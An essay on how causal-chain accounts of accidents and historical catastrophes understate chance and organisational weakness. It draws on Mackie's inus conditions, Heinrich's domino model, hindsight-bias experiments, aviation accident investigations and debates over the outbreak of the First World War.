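# Chance and organisational weakness in causal-chain accounts of catastrophe

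## What a causal chain says, and what it leaves out

A causal chain explains an outcome as a sequence of events, each leading to the next. Accident investigators write reports in this form, historians use it for wars and collapses, and people who study future catastrophes use it to describe how one might unfold. Safety researchers call such accounts linear models. *Models of Causation* (Toft, Dell and colleagues, 2012) contrasts them with models in which several factors act at the same time and together produce the accident. The same facts arranged in these two ways can give a reader very different ideas of how likely the accident was and what would have stopped it.

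### One accident, told twice

In an invented case, a plastic container in a packaging plant leaks oil onto the floor beside a conveyor. A worker walks past while reading a message from her supervisor about a changed order. She doesn't see the oil, slips, and throws out a hand, which goes between two unguarded rollers. She loses two fingers.

That sequence of leak, spill, distraction, slip and injury is a causal chain, and every link in it is true. The missing guard barely figures in it because a causal chain is a sequence of events and the absence of a guard is not one.

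A longer account starts eight months earlier, when mechanics took the guard off because it made jams slower to clear. Nobody put it back. Containers leaked most weeks, and no one had the job of mopping up between the cleaners' rounds. Supervisors routinely messaged people who were walking the floor. Two weeks before the injury, a man slipped at the same spot, fell away from the rollers and went back to work.

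In this version the spill is only the *trigger*, the event that starts the harmful sequence on a particular occasion. It combines with several *latent conditions*, weaknesses present in an organisation or system before the trigger, often for years. The man who fell the other way had a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The guard and the mopping are both *barriers*, technical or human safeguards that should stop a sequence before it does harm. Suppose both had lapsed because the plant manager counted every minute of stoppage against the shift. His rule is then a *common cause*, one condition that weakens several barriers at once, so that their failures are not independent. A plant where ordinary leaks and stumbles turn into amputations has *organisational fragility*, the tendency to let ordinary errors and shocks become serious harm.

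*Drawings, Posters and Metaphors in Safety Science* (Swuste, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) describes a Belgian manufacturer whose containers leaked product onto the floor, which lengthened the braking distance of pallet movers and made their loads unstable. Researchers there collected actual and possible accident scenarios from the literature, from interviews and from watching the work, rather than working backwards from a single crash. They then asked which management factors affected the barriers in those scenarios. One barrier was sandblasting the floors, which kept the pallet movers from slipping whichever container had leaked.

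### But-for causes and sufficient causes

*Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023), defends the psychologist James Reason, whose Swiss cheese model pictures safeguards as slices with holes in them. Hopkins distinguishes two meanings of "cause" that people tend to confuse when they discuss accidents. A *but-for cause*, or necessary cause, is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. A *sufficient cause* is a factor that brings about the outcome, given the other conditions in place. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is sufficient for the fall of the last, because nothing relevant is likely to change in the second or two between them. Hopkins thinks few situations of interest are like this, because nobody can list all the relevant factors, let alone hold them steady between the cause and the final consequence.

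The injury at the packaging plant has many but-for causes. The leak, the message and the missing guard were each necessary for the worker to lose her fingers, but none was sufficient. Oil had lain on that floor most weeks without hurting anyone. Hopkins points out that an injured worker's coming to work that day is also a but-for cause, though not a useful one. He proposes keeping only the but-for causes that somebody can control.

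Listing many causes is sensible for prevention, but the length of the list reflects the investigator's purpose and patience, not how strongly events were heading towards the outcome. A report with thirty but-for causes doesn't describe a more inevitable accident than a report with three. If anything, it describes a less inevitable one, since each but-for cause is a point where a small difference would have left everyone unhurt.

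Suppose that on any given shift there is a 1 in 50 chance of oil at that spot, a 1 in 20 chance that somebody then walks into it without looking and slips, and a 1 in 10 chance that a person who slips there falls towards the rollers. The guard is off, so nothing more has to go wrong, and the chance of the injury is the product of the three, or 1 in 10,000 per shift. An investigator could establish every step beyond doubt, and each would be a but-for cause, but the injury would still have been very unlikely that Tuesday. Its *contingency* was high, meaning that it depended on details that could easily have been different. A reader who finishes the report convinced that the injury had to happen has fallen for *false determinism*, an impression of inevitability that comes from how the events are told and not from the evidence.

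### Mackie's short-circuit

The but-for test has its own weakness when something else could have produced the same outcome. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave an account of causation that handles such cases in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). His example is a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short-circuit. They know that the short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. They also know that it was not sufficient, because the fire needed inflammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Mackie's account explains what the experts mean when they still blame the short-circuit.

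Mackie's answer is that the short-circuit was an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". He takes the initials and calls this an *inus* condition. Write $A$ for the short-circuit, $B$ for the inflammable material and $C$ for a well-placed sprinkler. Then $A$, $B$ and not-$C$ together guarantee the fire, and no two of them do so alone. Other complete sets exist too, one with the oil stove in it, another with a careless smoker, and so on. If $X$ stands for everything that has to accompany $A$, and $Y$ for all the other complete sets, the fire $P$ happens exactly when

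$$(A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y.$$

"$A$ caused the fire" means roughly that $A$ occurred, $X$ was in place, and none of the sets in $Y$ was complete on that occasion. Mackie stresses that people can know this without being able to specify $X$ or $Y$ fully.

A causal chain describes $A$ and as much of $X$ as the writer noticed. It cannot include $Y$, because nothing in $Y$ took place. But one has to examine $Y$ to find out whether the harm depended on this particular chain.

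Suppose there are nine other ways to lose fingers in the plant's rollers, such as catching a loose sleeve, grabbing for a dropped tool or tripping over a pallet. Each, like the oil spill, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury per shift, and can do so only when the guard is off. Over ten years of 250 shifts, the chance of at least one injury is about 22 per cent from oil spills alone and about 92 per cent from all ten routes. Stopping the leaks permanently would lower the 92 per cent to 89, while putting the guard back would lower it to nearly zero.

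The leak and the missing guard were both but-for causes of the injury on Tuesday. The but-for test gives no reason to rank one above the other, but Mackie's formula does. Under his formula, a factor may belong to every sufficient set, making it necessary for the result however the result comes about. In the example, the missing guard belongs to every set, while the oil belongs to only some.

Mackie also describes a case in which the but-for test plainly gives the wrong answer. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they hadn't, the head of their criminal organisation would have sent other members to do it. The crime would have happened without them, so they fail the test. Mackie still counts them as causes, because the crime actually came about through their actions. He then remarks, almost in passing, that one might add a "deeper cause", perhaps the existence of the organisation. He says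 that this makes no difference to his analysis, though it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to prevent the next crime.

Mackie's idea of a *causal field* also bears directly on triggers and latent conditions. He argues that every causal question has such a field, which is the range of cases within which the cause has to make the difference. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may mean why he developed it now and not earlier in his life, in which case the answer may be a dose of radiation. It may also mean why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, and radiation can't explain that difference because they were all exposed to it.

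The spilled oil explains why the injury at the plant happened on Tuesday and not on Monday, because the guard was off on both days. The missing guard explains why it happened at this plant and not at the one across the road, which had just as many spills. Investigators who ask only why an accident happened on a particular day will identify a trigger every time, even if they get every fact right.

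### Heinrich's dominoes

The causal chain leaves out a lot, but people adopted the image partly because it improved on earlier views of accidents. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), people regarded accidents at work as inevitable until the beginning of the twentieth century, and early investigators then looked for one main cause with a few subsidiary ones. The image of a chain at least suggested that somebody could prevent an accident by breaking a link.

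The best-known version comes from Herbert William Heinrich, who worked in the engineering and inspection division of the Travelers insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He drew on a review of 75,000 cases, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. TU Delft's *History of Safety Science* notes that he never shared the data. Both TU Delft and Swuste and colleagues date his domino model to 1941, the year of the book's second edition, so accounts that date it to 1931 are ten years too early.

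Heinrich's causal chain is a row of five dominoes: social environment and ancestry, fault of the person, unsafe act together with mechanical or physical hazard, accident, and injury. He wrote that the events invariably occur in a "fixed and logical order", and that the fall of the first domino brings down the whole row. Hopkins finds that none of the steps is automatic. Many people from the supposedly bad background never develop the faults, people with the faults don't necessarily act unsafely, unsafe acts often lead to no accident, and many accidents injure nobody.

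Heinrich himself concedes, two pages after introducing the dominoes, that "many things may occur to break the chain", and gives much the same examples. Hopkins calls this "a massive contradiction", and thinks it didn't trouble Heinrich because his book relied so little on the domino metaphor. Heinrich used the metaphor only once more, to show that prevention should concentrate on the unsafe act and the hazard just before the accident.

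Hopkins is right about the picture. A row of dominoes is a model of sufficient causes, and Heinrich conceded that his causes are not sufficient. But the first of Heinrich's "axioms", which Safety+Health quotes, is more carefully worded than the picture suggests. It states that an injury invariably results from "a completed sequence of factors". Read backwards from an injury, this means that the whole sequence is necessary for an injury, not that an injury must follow once the sequence starts. The axiom and the concession can therefore both be true. The domino image is misleading because it presents necessary causes as sufficient ones, and many accident reports make the same mistake without using the image.

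Some criticism of Heinrich may be unfair. Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, reviewed his work and that of his recent critics, and found that the critics often attribute claims to him without substantiating them. The more lasting problem with his model may be that it puts the unsafe act at the centre. In 1926, fifteen years before the dominoes, another American safety writer, Lewis DeBlois, had described accidents as a process with management decisions in the middle. Heinrich attributed 88 per cent of accidents to unsafe acts by workers and 10 per cent to unsafe conditions. In the packaging plant example, his row of dominoes has a place for the worker's inattention and the missing guard, but not for the manager who counted the stoppages.

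### Caused, likely, foreseeable

A reader of a finished causal chain may conclude that the outcome had causes, that it was likely beforehand, and that the people involved could have seen it coming. These three conclusions are easy to mistake for one another.

The idea that every event has causes is close to a working assumption. Mackie says that his analysis presupposes some necessary and sufficient condition for the result, however complex. If this is right, the injury on Tuesday had a sufficient condition, which included details as small as the angle of the worker's shoe. But so did the outcome of every uneventful Tuesday before it, including the one when a man slipped and landed unhurt. Since the assumption holds equally for the injury and the near miss, we can't use it to tell whether the plant had been safe or lucky.

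Likelihood depends on how often the conditions come together, and it also depends heavily on how one describes the outcome. What happened can be described as "an injury by way of an oil spill on this shift", which had a 1 in 10,000 chance, or as "an injury in those rollers within ten years", which had a 92 per cent chance.

According to Hopkins, the safety theorist Sidney Dekker doubts that retrospective analysis has any value, because the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins replies that investigators are looking for but-for causes, those without which the accident would not have happened, and that learning how an accident might have been prevented requires no prediction. This answers the objection about determinism, but I'd be wary of taking the reply further.

 

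Hopkins also expects the resulting recommendations to make similar accidents less likely, which is a forecast, if only a statistical one. Somebody has to judge that a worker will eventually stumble into the open rollers again, and that a guard is therefore more useful than a rule about reading messages. Prevention requires some estimate of the other ways the same harm could happen, even if no sufficient cause has been identified.

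Foreseeability concerns what particular people knew or could have found out, so it differs from likelihood. A hidden crack may make a failure very likely even though no available inspection would reveal it, and anyone can foresee a lightning strike that will probably never come. Foreseeability also varies from person to person. The mechanic who took the guard off could foresee a crushed hand, though not the oil, the message or that it would happen on a Tuesday, while the worker had no way to foresee her injury. Courts consider foreseeability when they decide whether somebody was negligent, and Hopkins accepts that hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once it is known, is at its worst in those judgments.

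Even a complete and accurate causal chain leaves two questions open. The first is how much chance was involved. If the container had held, or the worker had looked up, would the harm have happened another way, and how soon? The second is what made the event harmful, or why a worker in this plant lost two fingers because of a puddle of oil that someone across the road would have mopped up in five minutes.

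## Why a reconstructed accident looks inevitable

Accident investigators start with the deaths and work back to earlier events. This is a reasonable way to find but-for causes, but it discards most of the evidence that the outcome could have been different.

### Working backwards at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, smoothly but rather fast. For nine seconds after touchdown the pilots could not activate any braking mechanism, and the wheel brakes took thirteen seconds to become effective. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, went over an earth bank and burned. The first officer died, as did a passenger who was still in his seat when smoke filled the cabin.

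*An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, a textbook chapter, uses this accident to teach a formal version of backward reconstruction. The analyst typically lists 20 to 150 facts that might matter, drawn from a report that may run to hundreds of pages. The analyst then defines the accident, here the two deaths and the damage to the aircraft, and looks for the direct causes of each, the causes of those causes, and so on. Each link that passes the but-for test goes into a diagram of boxes and arrows.

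The first officer died because he struck the inside of the cockpit, and he struck it because the aircraft hit the bank. Both links pass the test. The passenger's death from carbon monoxide poisoning is harder to test. Imagining the cabin without the gas means imagining a smaller fire, therefore a gentler impact, therefore a slower approach, and by then perhaps no accident at all. The test gives no clear answer, so the analysis relies on the pathologist. The test also doesn't work for the damage to the aircraft, because the impact would have caused damage even without a fire.

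For sixteen of the Warsaw factors, testing each against every other would have taken 240 tests to confirm 25 links, so in practice analysts use intuition to choose which pairs to test.

### What drops out on the way

The odds assumed for the invented packaging plant give, on average, 199 oily shifts without an injury for every oily shift with one. Nobody slipped in 190 of those 199 shifts, and in the other nine somebody slipped but fell clear of the rollers. An investigator who starts from the severed fingers has no particular reason to come across any of the 199.

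Most aircraft that overrun a runway suffer only minor damage and don't catch fire. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* cites this as support for a causal link, since it suggests that the aircraft it analyses would not have burned if it had missed the bank. But the same fact is also evidence of how much the two deaths depended on what happened to lie beyond the runway, and the finished diagram leaves that fact out.

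*Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) makes a similar point about broken rules. An investigator who compares a crew's actions with the written procedures will almost always find a mismatch, but people also depart from procedures when nothing goes wrong. A breach therefore explains little until investigators know how often crews commit it without harm.

Working backwards from an accident also hides the other ways events could have gone. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), compares it to solving a maze from the exit, which can obscure the ways one might have got lost coming from the entrance. Dekker describes how an investigator working back from a crash finds a series of points at which the crew could have acted differently, and treats each as a choice between right and wrong. The pilots seldom faced two clear options.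 They were busy with several things at once, and at most of these points they had no sign that there was a decision to make.

Dekker's main example is a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, which investigators attributed partly to the crew's haste. The flight was almost two hours late, the captain had asked the first officer to keep the speed up in the descent, and ten minutes later the crew took four seconds to accept a straight-in approach to a different runway. Dekker objects that the investigators gathered such moments from more than half an hour of work, and that each had its own reasons at the time. He calls the resulting story a tautology, which seems too strong, because the first officer's remark that they would "have to scramble" is some evidence of haste. But someone looking only for signs of haste will miss any evidence that the crew was calm.

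False warnings disappear in much the same way. In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff traces his interest in the subject partly to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, which examined how people came to blame the naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack. Someone who works back from an attack finds only the signals that turned out to be true. A reader who learns of three missed warnings, but not of three hundred similar ones that came to nothing, will conclude that the commander was negligent.

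### Where investigators stop

Every but-for cause has but-for causes of its own, so an investigator has to choose where to stop. The Warsaw diagram goes back only as far as the collision with the bank, and the chapter leaves the earlier part to students as an exercise. The causal statements behind the diagram go back further, through the late brakes, the water on the runway and an extra 20 knots of speed to a passing weather front. None of them explains why the bank was there. The bank was as necessary to the deaths as the rain, and an analyst who asked why it was there would have traced the accident to the people who laid out the airport rather than to the crew or the weather.

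*Causal Analysis*, a chapter from a handbook on incident reporting, describes how such choices come about. Investigators short of money and time develop ad hoc stopping rules. Usually they present to the team or talk with safety managers, who then authorise the end of the inquiry. The remit also limits which causes they find. Investigators in a hospital scheme that covers one ward will find causes on that ward, and very few investigators look at the regulator's part in an incident unless they are independent of the regulator. When trains passed signals at danger, British investigators tended to concentrate on the drivers' vigilance and paid less attention to where the signals stood.

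Better methods only partly solve this. The same chapter cites McElroy, who found that analysts trained in one of the more advanced techniques still reached considerably different conclusions about the same incident.

People are an especially convenient place to stop tracing causes. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) cites an analysis by Holden of US aviation accidents investigated between 1999 and 2006. Investigators attributed 96 per cent of them in large part to the flight crew, and in 81 per cent people were the only reported cause. A but-for test would produce a high figure for crew involvement even if all pilots were excellent, because every airliner has a crew and there is nearly always something the crew could have done to avoid the crash. The 81 per cent is stronger evidence that investigators stop at people, because those reports gave no other cause.

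Dekker and colleagues, drawing on the engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that an investigator who thinks in chains of events needs an earlier event to explain each later one. A decision usually comes from habits, pressures and expectations, which are not events, so the investigator finds no earlier event to explain it and treats it as the root cause.

### Turning the findings into a story

Accident reports present events in the opposite order to the inquiry. In *Reconstructing Past Events*, Wang (2020) studied five plane-crash investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The investigators mostly reasoned from effects to causes, then wrote a narrative of the events leading to the outcome. Readers therefore learn about the trigger first and the deaths last, and they can't see the order in which the investigators discovered what happened.

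A reconstruction can also leave out the explanations that investigators tested and rejected. When TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, broke up off New York in 1996, investigators had to rule out a missile, a bomb and structural defects before they settled on an explosion of fuel and air in the centre wing tank. According to *Causal Analysis*, investigators sometimes omit ambiguous test results from their reports, or put a few details of negative ones in an appendix that doesn't circulate with the report.

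Even a scrupulous account of the rejected theories does not show that the accident had to happen. Ruling out a missile helps to establish what happened, but not whether the flight could have landed safely that night with the same vapour in the same tank. Readers who trust that a causal chain is correct may still wrongly conclude that the accident was inevitable.

### Judging with the outcome known

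Fischhoff measured how far people slide. He gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event and four possible outcomes. One of the events was the war that the British began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group of students received no outcome. Each of four other groups read one extra sentence, which presented one of the four outcomes as the true one, so three of these groups read something false. Everybody then estimated how probable each outcome had been in the light of the passage. For the Gurkha war, the average answers of the English-speaking students, about 20 to a group, were these:

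| Outcome | Probability given by students who received no outcome | Probability given by students who read that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Over four events and 24 such comparisons, the reported outcome always received a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. False reports had this effect as well as true ones. The reported outcome also affected which facts the students considered relevant. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a Hebrew-speaking group, students who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Readers who know the outcome seem to repeat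 some of the investigator's selection of facts.

Some of this shift may be sensible. A person who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about the Gurkhas, and Fischhoff concedes that nobody can say what the right probability for a single war would be. The shifts in his other two experiments are harder to excuse. In one, he gave 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known. In the other, 94 students guessed the answers of students who had not learned the result. Those who had been given an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not, crediting other students with foresight they did not have.

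Most of these students still did not believe the outcome was inevitable. In the first experiment, only 2.1 per cent of those who were told an outcome gave it a probability of 100 per cent. The rest thought the war could have gone another way, though they considered this less likely than people who didn't know the ending did.

Later research suggests a modest effect that depends on the materials. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.17, or about 3 per cent of the variation in people's judgments. Almanac-style general-knowledge questions could produce unusually large effects. Direct replications of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures.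 One of the failures was a 2025 attempt by Seda and colleagues, who concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well. Chen and colleagues also used 608 people to repeat a 1977 experiment on forward-looking judgments, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives the average effect as 0.40 standard deviations.

Fischhoff added only a single sentence, but an accident report gives a complete causal explanation, and the type of explanation may matter. In 1991, Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie found more hindsight bias when outcomes were attributed to stable causes than when they were attributed to chance. If the same holds for accidents, a report that leaves out luck will make the accident seem more predictable than one that mentions it.

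Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a decision, which psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed 20 students 15 medical decisions, and the students rated a decision more highly when it had turned out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of this online with 692 people. Each person read one version of a case in which a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. Depending on the version, either he or his physician chose to go ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, the decision scored 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed, although the risk was the same.

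The gap between ratings of successful and failed decisions was 1.10 standard deviations for physicians and 0.77 for patients. Both exceed the original figures of 0.53 and 0.21, but the two sets are hard to compare because each student in the original experiment rated both successes and failures. Most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants thought that the outcome should count, so the result reflects a widely held view about how to judge people more than a lapse of attention. Even the 44 who said that it should not count rated the successful decision higher. Every group was told an outcome, so the study cannot show whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it. Accident investigators mostly see decisions that ended badly, so they are nearly always in the position of the participants who read that the operation had failed.

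### The objection from complexity

Dekker and colleagues think that the trouble goes deeper than the psychology of readers. They find five assumptions in ordinary accident analysis, which they trace to the physics of Newton and the philosophy of Descartes:

- A system fails because one of its components fails, so investigators should look for the faulty part or person (decomposition).
- Causes match their effects in size, so a great disaster must come from a gross error.
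- People who take enough trouble can foresee harm.
- Investigators can reverse the sequence, starting from the outcome and recovering what led to it.
- Enough facts will add up to one complete and true account.

The critique's best counter-example to the assumption that a large effect must have a large cause is the space shuttle Columbia, lost in 2003 after foam from its external tank had struck it. NASA had gradually come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue rather than a flight safety issue. At the time, this was one of tens of thousands of similar decisions made under schedule and budget pressure, and nothing about it was as large as the disaster that followed. Fischhoff's experiments and those on outcome bias support both this point and the critique's point about foreseeability.

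The other assumptions are less common among investigators than Dekker and colleagues suggest. They note correctly that the investigators of the 747 lost off New York never found the "eureka part", the single broken component that would account for everything. But Wang's case study shows that the investigators still reached an explanation. Official reports also do not always claim complete knowledge. NASA had no data from the descent of the Mars Polar Lander, which it lost in 1999. Its review board named a premature engine shutdown as the probable cause but said it could not rule out other failures.

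Their own practice is also more conventional than their theory. When they discuss a Singapore Airlines crew who tried to take off from a closed runway at Taipei, they still trace a causal chain backward, but they follow it further before stopping. They start from a burnt-out taxiway light, move to the fact that international airport rules did not bind Taiwan, and from there to Taiwan's exclusion from the United Nations and the Chinese civil war.

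Dekker and colleagues propose replacing the single official account with several from people in different positions, even if these partly contradict one another. This would help decide which conditions belong in the analysis, since a maintenance worker and a regulator will notice different things. It doesn't help when the accounts disagree about a fact, such as whether the light at Taipei had burnt out. They deny that all descriptions are equally good, but they also hold that there is no procedure for deciding which narrative is correct. An airport manager with money for either new lights or new training needs some way to decide.

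### What the but-for reply settles

Hopkins's reply to Dekker, that prevention needs but-for causes and not predictions, answers much of this. The claim that the passenger at Warsaw would have lived if the aircraft had stopped on the runway can be true even if nobody could have foreseen his death, the cause was less dreadful than the effect, and the list of causes is incomplete. A chain of causes traced backward from an accident can be sound as long as it is used only to show that each factor was necessary. Dekker had conceded almost as much in 2002, when he wrote that asking what people could have done may help in finding countermeasures. He objected to investigators offering the answer as an explanation of why people acted as they did.

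The reply works less well the further back a chain goes. Every but-for claim includes a forecast of what would have happened if one thing had been different. The Warsaw analysis concludes that the first officer would have survived without the impact, because the other pilot got out and crews in other overruns don't generally die this way. That forecast is safe, since the imagined day is close to the real one and there are other accidents to compare it with. For the carbon monoxide, the imagined day was already too different from the real one for the test to be conclusive. Nobody can say with any confidence whether the crew at Taipei would have found the right runway if Taiwan had belonged to the United Nations. Perhaps the airport would have had better lights, and perhaps they would have helped. A report that draws every link with the same arrow hides these differences in certainty.

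The writer of a causal chain cannot control what readers infer from it. An investigator may claim only that each event was necessary for the accident, and a court or a journalist may still get the impression that the crew should have foreseen it. Fischhoff explicitly told his second group of students to disregard the outcome, but they could not.

### Wording and method

Warning readers about hindsight at the front of a report would probably achieve little. In Fischhoff's experiments, telling participants to ignore the outcome reduced the average hindsight effect from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

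Changing what people read, and in what order, looks more promising. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Sezer and colleagues reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the intentions behind a decision before asking them to evaluate it. An accident report could do the same by setting out what the crew were trying to do and what they knew, in the order they learned it, before describing the crash. Dekker similarly recommends that investigators reconstruct why an action made sense at the time.

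Some changes involve only phrasing. "The late braking led to the collision" suggests that the braking alone caused the collision, while "without the late braking the aircraft would probably have stopped in time" claims only what the but-for test can support. The Mars Polar Lander board named a probable cause and kept the alternatives open within a few lines.

Investigators can also state in the report where the inquiry stopped and why, whether it ran out of money, reached the end of its remit or had no more evidence to follow. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* instructs investigators to record what they did and why throughout the process, and *Causal Analysis* asks all investigators to document the support for their findings in detail. A reader who knows that the analysis stopped at the earth bank will not mistake the bank for the origin of the accident.

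Giving readers figures from uneventful days probably helps most, because it adds information rather than requiring them to forget some. A report can list each missed warning with the number of similar warnings that came to nothing, and each breach of procedure with how often crews commit it and land safely. Such figures are often hard to get, since few organisations keep good records of uneventful days. None of the experiments above used a real accident report, so the size of the benefit is a guess, but adding the information can take very little effort. In the Warsaw case, it would have taken one more sentence, saying that most aircraft that run off a runway do not burn.

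## Would it have happened anyway? Measuring contingency

A but-for claim compares what happened with a single imagined alternative, such as a Warsaw runway with no earth bank beyond it. To judge how much a disaster depended on luck, we need to consider many alternatives and have some idea how many would end in the same harm. Philosophers of history have defined this kind of dependence, and bridge engineers have a formula for it.

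### Contingency as a matter of degree

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem treats contingency and necessity as two ends of one scale. An outcome is contingent to the extent that small changes in the starting conditions would have prevented it, and necessary to the extent that many different paths lead to it. In *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009) she connects both to degrees of stability. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, but a marble released on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side, depending on tiny differences in where it starts.

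A "necessary" outcome here is one that hardly depends on any particular factor, because something else would have caused it anyway. This is nearly the opposite of what the word means in "necessary cause".

Ben-Menahem's definition separates contingency from chance, and necessity from causation. The marble in the bowl and the marble on the ridge obey the same laws, so both outcomes have causes, and the marble on the ridge is contingent even if nothing about its fall is random. Each roll of a die is a matter of chance, but a hundred rolls are practically certain to include a six. The definition also allows for tendencies in history without supposing that history has a goal, just as a marble can tend towards the bottom of a bowl without having one.

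An outcome's place on the scale depends on how one describes it, as in the packaging plant example. It also depends on how large a change one still counts as small, and on how much time one allows for the same harm to occur in the alternative history.

All this requires reasoning about things that did not happen. Ben-Menahem argues in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* that historians can't avoid it, because saying that an event made a difference implies a claim about what would have followed without it.

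### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Within six weeks the great powers of Europe were at war. The killing itself was extremely contingent. Conspirators had already thrown a bomb at the archduke that day, but he stayed in the city. His driver then took a wrong turning and stopped to back up. A Washington Times review (2014) of a book by the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow adds that Princip's pistol might have jammed or his arm might have been unsteady.

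The war could still have been close to inevitable if another crisis would have started it. Lebow therefore also argues that the chance of a general war was about to pass, a claim Goertz and Levy (2005) summarise in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*. If war had not come in 1914, he argues, within three years shifts in military power would have left Germany unable to fight on two fronts.

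Jack Levy accepts the trend but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that German leaders could see their advantage shrinking, so they would have created another pretext while they still had the opportunity. Two other contributors to the same volume also give the assassination less weight, suggesting that events like it were bound to occur. William Thompson points to the number of rivalries among the powers, and Paul Schroeder to the principles on which they conducted foreign policy. Schroeder also reverses the usual question by asking what could have kept the peace, and concludes that leaders would have found it almost impossible to do everything peace required.

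All of them accept that the assassination helped to start the war in 1914. They disagree about whether war would have come in 1915, 1916 or 1917 if the archduke had survived. The most relevant evidence comes from the years just before the assassination. Levy and Mulligan (2021) ask why the crisis of July 1914 became a great-power war when those of 1905, 1908–9, 1911 and 1912–13 did not, although international and domestic conditions were similar. Slowly changing conditions can't explain the difference. Their answer includes a shift in power and alliances in the Balkans, and the assassination itself, which removed the most effective advocate of peace in Vienna.

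A border incident or a quarrel over a port would have left Franz Ferdinand alive to argue against war, which weakens the popular image of Europe as a powder keg that any spark could have set off. Levy, who argued in 2005 that Germany would have found another pretext, now describes the assassination as more than a pretext. The two positions are compatible, since Germany might have tried another pretext and failed, but the second leaves more room for chance.

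There is a similar debate about the Second World War. Goertz and Levy quote John Mueller, who thinks the war would most probably never have happened without Hitler, and who lists ways Hitler might have dropped out of history. He might have died of influenza in 1919, or been shot in the Munich putsch of 1923 in place of the man marching next to him. The list is good evidence that Hitler's career was contingent, but it shows that the war was contingent only if nobody else would have started one. Mueller relies on a separate claim to support that condition, that the major nations of Europe were not on a collision course.

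### A model with many triggers

A simple model makes these disagreements easier to see. Suppose that there are $k$ possible triggers a year, and that each has the same probability $f$ of turning into disaster. One trigger passes harmlessly with probability $1-f$. If the triggers are independent, all of them pass harmlessly with probability $(1-f)^k$, so the yearly risk of at least one disaster is

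$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

The number $f$ is a crude measure of fragility. It covers every barrier between the trigger and the harm, including the possibility that several fail together for a shared reason. With ten triggers a year and a 5 per cent chance that each ends badly, the results are:

| Change | $k$ | $f$ | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.05 | 40% |
| Remove one trigger | 9 | 0.05 | 37% |
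| Remove nine triggers | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Make each trigger ten times less likely to end in disaster | 10 | 0.005 | 5% |

Identifying the trigger of last year's disaster and eliminating it for good lowers the risk from 40 per cent to 37. When the risk is small, it is roughly $k \times f$, so dividing either number by ten has about the same effect. In practice, reducing $f$ is usually the better choice, because one accident tends to teach people about one trigger, while a single guard or wall can act on all ten triggers.

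In the model, contingency also depends on the length of time considered. If one of a year's ten triggers caused a disaster, the other nine would still have carried a 37 per cent risk without it. The year would probably have passed without a disaster, so the disaster was fairly contingent as an event of that year. Over ten years, removing that one trigger leaves 99 others, and the chance of at least one disaster is above 99 per cent, which makes a disaster at some point in the decade almost necessary.

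This assumes that the triggers are independent and that $f$ stays constant. Real triggers are often neither equal nor independent. If one of the ten has a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster and the other nine have 1 per cent each, the yearly risk is 36 per cent, and removing the dangerous one lowers it to 9 per cent. Removing a single trigger also matters a lot when there are only two or three, when it sets off the others, or when it damages a barrier, as the shooting of Franz Ferdinand did. If the danger will soon pass, a delay may be enough to avoid disaster.

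Removing a trigger can also do less to prevent a catastrophe than the model predicts. In Levy's account, German leaders would have found another pretext if the first had been missing, much as the head of Mackie's criminal organisation would have sent other members to commit the crime. Such triggers are not independent, because someone supplies a new one when the old one fails.

Fragility may also vary from year to year. If $f$ is zero in half of all years and 10 per cent in the rest, the average is still 5 per cent, but the chance of a disaster in a random year falls from 40 per cent to 33 per cent. In the years when $f$ is 10 per cent, the chance is 65 per cent.

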